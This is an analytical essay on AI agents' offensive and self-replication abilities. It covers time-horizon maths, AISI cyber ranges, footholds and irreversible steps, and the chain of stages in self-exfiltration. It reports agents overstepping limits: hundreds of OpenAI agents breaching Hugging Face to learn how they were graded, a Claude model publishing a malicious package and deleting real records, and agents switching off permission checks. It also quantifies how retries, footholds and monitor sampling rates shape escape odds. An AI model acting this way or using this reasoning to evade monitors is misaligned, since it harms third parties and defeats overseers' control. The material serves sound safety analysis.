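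Results on shorter tasks support the same conclusion. A constant failure rate that gives 46% success at three hours would give an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Naam calculated an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, even after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from Google's. Naam found that extrapolations from benchmark scores gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on work tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard the institute expects of employees.

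Success rates depend on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching a run and 25% for writing serving code. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar reported a broader breakdown, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A project that needed an agent to write serving code, launch a run and then monitor it would succeed about 7% of the time if the three were independent. The monitoring step would hardly change that result, so a high score on it is no reason for alarm about the whole project. The low score on serving code is reassuring only if the project needs new code of that kind.

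### From software tests to hostile settings

Benchmark tasks differ from an attack in ways that mostly favour the agent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger society, and quotes METR's list of how its tasks differ from real ones. In METR's tasks, a program scores the work, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. An agent stealing weights would also get clear feedback on some steps, since a copied model either runs or doesn't. But it might not be able to tell whether anybody had noticed, and a careless command that would be harmless in a test could end the attempt. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. AISI's hacking tests have so far had no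 active defenders, although the institute plans to add them.

The length of the dangerous task, t in each formula, is also a guess, because nobody has timed a group of experts stealing a model from a leading AI company. The guess has to be the time the task would take someone new to it, because METR's times come from such people. According to Naam, an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, so a job that takes the company's own engineer an hour could count as a ten-hour task.

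Other features of the tests understate what agents can do. AISI's token cap and simple harness both lower agents' scores, and AISI found that performance on longer simulated attacks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. An agent with access to a company's computing cluster might be able to use far more tokens.

These uncertainties can matter more than the choice of curve. Suppose a theft would take an expert 40 hours, and k is 0.7. An agent with a 16-hour horizon, near the top of METR's range, would have about a 27% chance of succeeding in one try. If its horizon in real conditions were two hours, closer to what OpenAI's data imply, the chance would be about 0.35%. A hundred independent tries would then give it about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once, but only if its failures had different causes and nobody stopped it after the first one.

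## Partial progress, footholds and steps that cannot be undone

In the estimates for a 40-hour theft, each attempt after a failure starts from nothing, but failed attempts at real projects often leave something usable behind. A *foothold* is access or a resource gained through partial progress that remains usable after the attempt ends, so the next attempt can start partway through.

Footholds take several forms. A credential, such as a password or a digital key, works until its owner cancels it. Control of a machine lasts until somebody cleans the machine or switches it off. A file that an agent publishes can keep affecting the people who download it, even after the agent stops running. Knowledge can also be a foothold, because an agent that is running out of time can leave notes where another agent will find them.

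AISI's *Incident Report* describes a failure of this kind. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with the internet open, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. But one agent had left accounts and files online, with public instructions for reusing them, and later agents on the same exercise found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site where this happened, to remove what remained.

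### How saved progress changes the arithmetic

An agent that gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of finishing in one run. If it gains a foothold at step five, it can retry the second half without repeating the first. Each half succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of completing both in a single run is still 11%, but retries become much more effective. Three tries at the whole project give a 29% chance of finishing, while six half-length tries, which involve at most the same number of steps, give a 64% chance.

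The difference grows with the length of the project. If every mistake sends the agent back to the start, it needs an average of (1/pᵐ − 1)/(1 − p) attempted steps to complete m in a row, where p is the success rate per step. The table applies this formula with a success rate of 80% per step.

| Footholds | Average step attempts, 10-step project | Average step attempts, 30-step project |
|---|---|---|
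| None | 42 | About 4,000 |
| After every fifth step | 21 | 62 |
| After every step | 13 | 38 |

Effort grows exponentially with the length of a project that has no footholds, but only in proportion to length when footholds come regularly. It therefore matters more how the agent's time horizon compares with the work between footholds than how it compares with the whole project. The agent with a two-hour horizon had about a 0.35% chance of completing a 40-hour theft in one go, so it would need about 280 tries on average. If the theft could be split into ten four-hour parts, each leaving a foothold, the same curve gives a 32% chance for each part. The agent would then need about 31 tries on average, each at a single four-hour part.

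This calculation favors the agent because it assumes that the foothold survives until the next try and that whoever makes that try knows about it. If the owner cancelled the stolen password after each failure, the agent would return to its original odds. Some projects also have long stretches of work that produce no lasting progress, and mistakes the agent doesn't notice can persist too.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

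Most benchmarks record only whether an agent finished. AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, also record how far it got. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The other, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The results therefore apply to an intruder who is already inside a network where nobody is looking for intruders.

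In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions of The Last Ones. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The last column of the table gives the success rate each step would need if all steps were equally hard.

| Model | Range | Average steps completed | Full completions | Equal per-step rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
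| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | – | 3 of 10 | 96% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | – | 6 of 10 | 98% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | – | 3 of 10 | 84% |

An improvement of two percentage points per step doubled the completion rate on the longer range. But ten runs are too few to measure these rates precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a per-step rate of 92% to 99%.

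The conversion also wrongly assumes that one failed step ends the run and that every step is equally likely to fail. An agent on a range can retry a step until it runs out of tokens, so 96% is the chance that it eventually completes a step, not that it succeeds on the first try. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The same version of Mythos Preview appears to have a step rate of 84% on one range and 98% on the other, mostly because AISI divided the two attacks into steps of different sizes.

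The average number of steps completed gives a rough idea of where runs failed. If each step had a 96% success rate and any failure ended the run, the first Mythos Preview would have completed about 18 steps on average, and its unfinished runs would have stopped after about 12. It actually averaged 22, which means its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, so failures were concentrated in the second half of the attack. By that point an intruder in a real network would probably control several machines, and a second intruder who took them over would have mainly the hard steps left. AISI's completion rates measure separate attempts, so they don't account for intruders who build on earlier attempts.

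A high step count can also exaggerate how close an agent came. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's research paper on the ranges, covers seven models released up to February 2026. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack. AISI has since raised that estimate to 20 hours.

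With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59% and brought Opus 4.6's average to 16 steps. The paper found that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps, with no sign of a plateau. Raising the budget takes no special skill. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

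More tokens presumably help because they allow more retries at each step. The measured success rate per step therefore depends on the token budget as well as the model, and someone with a larger budget than the evaluator's should expect a higher rate.

Later models did better. TechInformed reported in July that the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, and that the best two finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, averaged 17. AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest so far, "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that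 ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true rate as low as 78%, which is still well above the 30% that the first Mythos Preview achieved on a much weaker network eight months earlier.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. The agents designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems they encountered, and they repaired their own tools. This is some evidence against the view that agents recover poorly from their mistakes, at least when a failed attempt has no consequences.

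Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system responding to alerts. AISI had switched off some protections that didn't work in the simulation, and a configuration error put the agents further inside the network than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better harnesses, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

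### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The ranges test one agent at a time, but in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, hundreds of agents built on one another's progress. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and intended each to work alone. Of these tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

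OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board in a shared software store. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines the investigators' timeline with OpenAI's account.

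| Date | What agents gained | What remained for others to use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | A message board | Findings, files and requests for help |
| 8–9 July | Access to the internet and control of an outside machine | A base for the later attack |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which were publicly exposed | The credentials, which an agent posted on the board |
| 11 July, early morning | The ability to read files on a Hugging Face server | The method and some of the company's internal credentials |
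| 11 July, afternoon | The ability to run commands there, eventually on 41 machines | A program through which agents could keep sending instructions |
| 11–12 July, overnight | Administrator-level access to groups of machines | More credentials and copies of private data |

The agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The company's reconstruction of the whole campaign, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents copied four private code repositories and reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks.

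Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks. OpenAI had first suggested that they were trying to find the benchmark's answers. Some agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they wrongly assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained that way. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores without attacking anyone.

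Different agents made the breakthroughs. One found the credentials and later a way to read files, another reproduced the method and shared it, and a third was the first to run commands. Some runs helped the others because they failed. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and passed on the results. Early on, one agent sent a file of its findings to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents.

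Sharing progress can greatly improve a group's chance of success. In an invented example with five stages, each agent has a 0.5% chance of making the breakthrough at any given stage. If 700 agents try independently and share every success, the group has a 97% chance of getting through each stage and an 86% chance of completing all five. If each agent had to complete all five stages alone, the chance that any of the 700 would finish is about two in a billion. Real agents that run on the same model are far from independent, so the true benefit is smaller. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they worried that its analysis had made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. They still thought the group had reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. A success rate measured on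 isolated agents would have been a poor guide to what these agents could do together.

The footholds also remained usable after the runs that produced them had ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because something outside their control ended them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's own systems, and used them to regain administrator access to the software store without repeating the original break-in.

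Removing existing footholds didn't stop agents from creating more. Agents had used a message board since May, and in late June they took control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and replaced it with a fresh copy the next day, which erased the board. By 8 July, agents had built a new one using a different method. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained while the earlier board existed, and training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Some of the useful knowledge may therefore have been in the weights, where reinstalling the software could not remove it.

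Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged it, but on 16 July the company still didn't know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert about the separate activity inside its systems. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led staff to the first message board, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run.

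### The Mythos 5 package upload

A single agent can also use partial progress to gain access it could not have gained directly. Anthropic analysed one such case when it reviewed four break-ins by its models, the three mentioned earlier and one it found later. All four happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built, with prompts stating that the models had no internet access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

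In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, and it first tried to get one by paying for a phone number. It attempted to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. It then found a free way to register and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

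Many steps in this run failed, but none of the failures ended it. The model could keep looking for another way to register, and once it had published the package, only one of the systems that installed it had to leak something useful. If each of fifteen systems had a 10% chance of doing so, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did. The published package was a foothold that worked on its own, so the model didn't have to register again for each new victim.

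Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased and that the model had good evidence that it was not. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply to the real world.

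### Which steps people can undo

The consequences of a failed attempt depend on whether people can reverse the steps that succeeded. The table sorts steps from these incidents, and a few related ones, by how hard they are to undo.

| Step | Can people undo it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a password or access token | Yes | The owner can cancel it, and it then stops working for everyone who has it |
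| Proposing a malicious code change | Yes, until somebody accepts it | The maintainer can reject the change before anyone runs the code |
| Deleting records | Yes, if there is a backup | The owner can restore the records, but without a backup they may be gone for good |
| Taking administrator control of many machines | At high cost | The owner can't easily tell which machines are clean, and may have to rebuild them all |
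| Copying a key that creates credentials | At high cost | The thief can make new credentials until the owner replaces the key and stops every system from accepting the old one |
| Publishing a malicious package | At high cost once people install it | The repository can delete its copy, but everyone who installed the package has to clean up separately |
| Copying private data | No | Nobody can be sure of having found every copy |
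| Releasing a model's weights, or an agent copying its own weights out | No | Others can run and copy the model where its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it |

The recovery at OpenAI shows how much work and disruption the middle group causes. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also started to rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage. It then stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

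The same step can become harder to undo with time. Cancelling a stolen password prevents further use, but it doesn't retrieve anything the thief has already copied. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials on 13 July, some agents recorded that their access had stopped working, but by then others had been copying private data for two days. In another incident in Anthropic's review, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A good backup would restore the deleted records but wouldn't undo the download.

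The position of the first irreversible step can therefore matter more than the length of the project. In the ten-step example with an 80% success rate per step, an agent finishes 11% of its runs. If the fourth step is irreversible, the agent completes that step in 41% of runs (0.8⁴). Someone who looked only at the completion rate would underestimate the chance of lasting harm by almost a factor of four. At Hugging Face, the agents apparently found nothing that would have helped them fool a grader, but they had already copied the private data.

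## Self-exfiltration: a chain that has to succeed once

An agent that tries to exfiltrate its own weights needs to succeed only once, because nobody can take back a completed copy. But success requires a chain of steps, and the developer can interfere with some much more easily than others.

### Four stages

An agent has to reach the weights file, move it out of the developer's network, store it somewhere and run the model there. In practice, it would have to arrange the destination before starting the transfer. The table's entries are general judgements, and a particular developer's systems could differ.

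| Stage | Can the agent retry? | Would the developer see a failure? | Is success permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Only if the failure goes unnoticed | Probably, because a refused request usually leaves a record | No, the developer can withdraw the access |
| Moving them out | Yes after a dropped connection, but probably not after an alarm | Often, because the file is so large | Yes, once the whole file is out, because the developer can't recall it |
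| Having somewhere to put them | Yes, with another host or another machine | Probably not, because it happens elsewhere | No, the host can close the account |
| Running them there | Yes, for as long as the copy survives | Probably not | No, the model stops when the hardware does |

Developers put most of their defences around the first two stages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the company requires two people to approve access to weights and allows only approved programs to run. It also makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session can be used.

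Whether a theft is permanent depends partly on how many copies exist. While the only stolen copy is on one rented disk, the disk's owner could still wipe it if the developer contacted them quickly enough.

A stolen copy is of little use until someone can run it, and the largest models need several specialised processors with a lot of memory. But the hardware can come later, and somebody else might supply it. In February, Anthropic pointed out that an outside server may be less secure than Anthropic's own, so criminals could steal the weights from there even if the model never operated by itself.

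An agent that can retry after a failure needs much less reliability at each stage. Suppose it succeeds on 30% of its tries at each stage. If any failure inside the company ends the attempt, but the agent can try each stage outside the company up to ten times, it would get its weights out and running about 8.5% of the time. If it could also try each stage inside the company ten times, it would succeed 89% of the time. For an even chance of success, it would need a 71% success rate per try without retries inside the company, and 17% with them.

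### How long the copying takes

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or less than 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's list of ten security controls includes limits on outgoing data.

Such a limit turns a brief transfer into a long one, which has to go unnoticed the whole time. The table shows the chance of going unnoticed at two constant detection rates. The speeds are examples, not any company's actual limits.

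| Outgoing speed | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1% detection an hour | At 5% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 97% | 87% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 76% | 24% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 6% | Less than one in a million |

To stop half of 17-minute transfers, a developer would need a 92% chance per hour of noticing them, compared with 2.5% per hour for 28-hour transfers.

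The limit caps the success rate of the whole chain, though the agent doesn't need much more skill, since a file transfer mostly continues by itself. If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing each hour, an agent that made no mistakes at any other stage would still succeed only 24% of the time. The agent could raise that figure by getting better at avoiding notice, but not by getting better at breaking in.

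A slow transfer also gives people time to respond. Much of Anthropic's monitoring reviews what agents have already done. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, the company expected to catch a rogue deployment before it led to most other harms, but made an exception for quick attacks such as taking the weights. A 17-minute theft could be over before anyone reviewed the first suspicious action, but a 28-hour theft would probably still be under way if the review came the same day.

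Recent incidents suggest that the review might not happen the same day. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an August 2026 article about AI models hacking real systems during tests, reports that detection took at least several days in every case it covered, and sometimes weeks or months. A developer would have to limit transfers to about 1.7 megabytes a second for one terabyte to take a week. Developers presumably watch their weights more closely than their test environments, so they might notice a theft sooner.

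The constant hourly rate is also a simplification. If none of a company's alarms respond to a particular kind of traffic, that traffic may be as safe from detection in its twenty-eighth hour as in its first. And an agent that loses its connection for some ordinary reason may be able to keep what it has already copied and continue from there.

### Tests of the skill

*RepliBench*, a set of replication tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, included a task in which agents had to copy a model's weights to another server. The protections varied in strength, and in some versions the weights were encrypted. Models at the time struggled with the more realistic defences, and AISI named this as one of a few obstacles that kept them from replicating.

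AISI reported which groups of tasks the best model had a better than 50% chance of solving within ten tries. An agent could reach that standard with a success rate of only 7% per try, if the tasks were equally hard and the tries independent. Ten tries is reasonable for downloading something from a public website, but generous for stealing from a company that investigates failed attempts. Passing this measure would therefore not show that an agent could steal weights on its first attempt.

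Defences that stopped the models of early 2025 might not stop today's. Agents have since broken through AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the simulation had no security staff to stop them.

The closest later test is the 2026 break-in experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, in some runs the agent gave the credentials it had found to a subagent, which copied the weights and harness. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, thought the results might look far less alarming in a real company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly also doubted that an agent could send 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it hacked a new machine without being noticed.

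The Palisade experiment tested the later stages of the chain more than the first, because the agents didn't have to reach weights that a developer was protecting. In 2025 the AI Security Institute listed end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as work still to do, and the experiment didn't fill that gap. The most important success rate, for reaching guarded weights while people are watching, has the least evidence.

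### Anthropic's case that escape is unlikely

Without a direct test, Anthropic has argued from several weaker pieces of evidence, which it calls mitigating factors and rates by strength. The table shows how its ratings changed between February and April 2026, and groups the factors by whether they concern the model's capability, the model's propensity or the company's security.

| Mitigating factor | Kind of reason | February, Claude Opus 4.6 | April, Claude Mythos Preview |
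|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no apparent hidden goal of operating on its own | Propensity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring would detect a failed attempt | Security and capability | Moderate | Weak |
| Other protections would block the theft | Security | Weak | Weak |
| An escaped model would struggle to fund and maintain itself | Capability | Weak | Not listed |
| An escaped model could do only limited harm | Capability | Moderate | Moderate |

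The capability reasons have weakened most. In February, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 would fail visibly much more often than it would succeed. In April, it wrote only that Mythos Preview "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". It no longer listed the difficulty of self-funding as a separate factor, though it still thought running a covert operation would be near or beyond the model's limits.

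This probably explains the lower rating for monitoring. Anthropic had become more confident that it would detect a failed attempt, rating detection "more likely than not" in February and "likely" in April. But a model that often succeeds the first time makes fewer failed attempts that could serve as warnings, even if monitoring has improved. Anthropic was also slightly less sure that a model planning an escape would reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

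The propensity rating stayed moderate. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had hidden goals that would lead it to escape. It thought that if the model did try, it would most likely be as an extreme way around an obstacle in a long, difficult task, and it didn't expect a model that was reckless in this way to hide what it was doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke rules to complete an assignment, which makes this explanation more plausible but the absence of hidden goals less reassuring.

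Models have attempted self-exfiltration in artificial settings. According to Futurism, an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive in a simulation after learning that it faced shutdown. The AI Security Institute cites Anthropic research in which models tried to exfiltrate their weights when training rewarded behaviour that conflicted with their values. These experiments show that some conditions can produce an attempt, but not how often those conditions arise in ordinary work. That frequency matters because one success is enough. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts would be 63%.

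In April, Anthropic argued that its security would prevent such a long series of attempts. It thought any single attempt was "somewhat unlikely" to succeed, and that it would probably detect a failed attempt and strengthen its defences before the model had made many more. This argument depends on how much of the models' activity anyone checks. According to ai.rud.is, by August one of Anthropic's monitors covered all the written reasoning from common agent harnesses, and another checked 25% of significant actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools.

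If a theft took twenty suspicious actions and the second monitor sampled each one independently, it would check at least one of them 99.7% of the time at the higher sampling rate, but only 4% of the time at the lower one. It would still have to recognise the sampled action as suspicious.

Anthropic's August report also describes a case that no monitor covered. As ai.rud.is recounts it, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. A theft under the same conditions might have left no comparable clue, because copying a file doesn't delete anything. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its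 monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Anthropic designed the protections on the weights to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. An agent that works inside the company already has some of an insider's access, and recent models are skilled at hacking. Such an agent may have more in common with the attackers these protections exclude than with those they were designed to stop.

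In August, Anthropic's central claim was that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In thezvi's account, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi thought it was probably true for now, but noted that the evidence came from evaluations, which a model good at hiding its abilities might recognise as tests. The claim supports both the propensity and the security reasons, because Anthropic can only infer good intentions from good behaviour if the model couldn't have hidden bad behaviour. The three kinds of reason are therefore less independent than they look, since a single improvement in capability could weaken all of them.

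### Leaving a sandbox is not taking the weights

News reports often say a model "escaped" when it got out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment where a developer runs or tests an agent. In these cases the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can still stop the agent by shutting down the model. That would no longer work after a successful self-exfiltration, because the model would have copied its weights elsewhere.

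*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking into other systems, breaking out of containment, full escape and insider infiltration. As of October 2026, the first two had happened and the others remained hypothetical. No publicly reported incident has involved a model both leaving a sandbox and taking its own weights.

Even leaving a sandbox is less common than the headlines suggest. Of the hacking-test incidents that Transformer covered in August, only the attack on Hugging Face involved breaking out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in three others, the models got online because an outside evaluator's environment was misconfigured. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

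At least one more break-out happened outside those hacking tests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Futurism mentions Anthropic's account of a test in which a preview version of Mythos got out of its sandbox and messaged a researcher.

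These cases are evidence about only part of the chain. An agent that can open a route to the internet has overcome one obstacle to moving a file out. But a message or a table of results is tiny, so sending one doesn't test whether anyone would notice a terabyte leaving. The agents also had no apparent reason to look for their weights, so the incidents don't show whether the agents could have reached them.

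### Open-weight models need no exfiltration

An agent running on an open-weight model can skip the stages inside the company because its weights are already public. It needs only somewhere to put the weights and hardware to run them. In the earlier example, with a 30% success rate per stage and ten tries at each outside stage, skipping the inside stages would raise its chance of success from 8.5% to 94%. It could also fail repeatedly without alerting the developer, who can't see what happens on other people's machines.

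CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Claude, whose developer detected people using it in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts. Users of an open-weight model can run it where its developer has no such oversight, and can also remove its safety training. Anthropic's argument from lack of propensity would then offer little protection, since a person could train or instruct the model to spread.

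For open-weight models, the main remaining safeguard at this point in the chain is that they tend to be less capable than closed models, though the gap varies by task. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot acknowledges its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but says it outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

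An agent running on a closed model could also take this shortcut. It could download an open-weight model and install it on an outside machine, much as the agents in the Palisade experiment copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. The closed model would not have escaped, and its developer could still shut it down, but the open-weight model would keep running.

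## Which parts of replication agents fail

An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, but it still has to get a machine, install itself there, start the copy and keep it running. Researchers first tested these tasks separately. Later experiments combined several of them in one run, at first on machines the agent could already use and then on machines it had to break into.

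### Tests of separate tasks

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. The researchers believed most of the tasks were considerably easier than replicating in the real world. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password in a file or looking up a number on Wikipedia. None managed to install a small language model on a rented server. They often repeated a failing command, or blamed their credentials when the problem was a mistake in their code. One agent, which had to make sure its own program would restart after a crash, tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if the program had really been running on that machine.

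RepliBench is much broader, with 20 families of tasks in four domains. The AI Security Institute derived these by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. The tests ran in isolated environments, with simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible.

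| Domain | Example task | How models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled with the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, raise money, pass an identity check | Good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; no success at the identity check |
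| Replicating onto machines | Install a model and harness across a network, so that the copy can do the same | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak |

The institute tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of success within ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. It reached that standard on the hardest version of nine families. Some of the failures had little to do with ability, so a more willing model with the same skills would have scored higher. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Others skipped a subtask that seemed unethical or ended the run early.

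As explained earlier, an agent can reach this standard with a success rate of only about 7% per try. The measure therefore wouldn't distinguish an agent that barely reached the standard in all four domains from one with a 95% success rate per task. But if replication required one task from each domain, with only one try at each, the first agent would finish about once in 50,000 runs and the second 81% of the time.

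Separate tests also give the agent a correct starting point each time. In a real replication attempt, an agent that rented a machine with too little memory might not discover the mistake until it tried to start the copy. The institute therefore claimed only that a model that fails any of the component tasks probably can't replicate, not that a model that passes them all can.

Even that limited claim holds only if the agent has no way around a failed task. An agent that fails every identity check can't use a provider that requires one, but it might find a provider that doesn't, or break into a machine instead of renting one. When Claude Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number, it similarly found a free way to register its package.

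### The trend up to 2025

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models from different years on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

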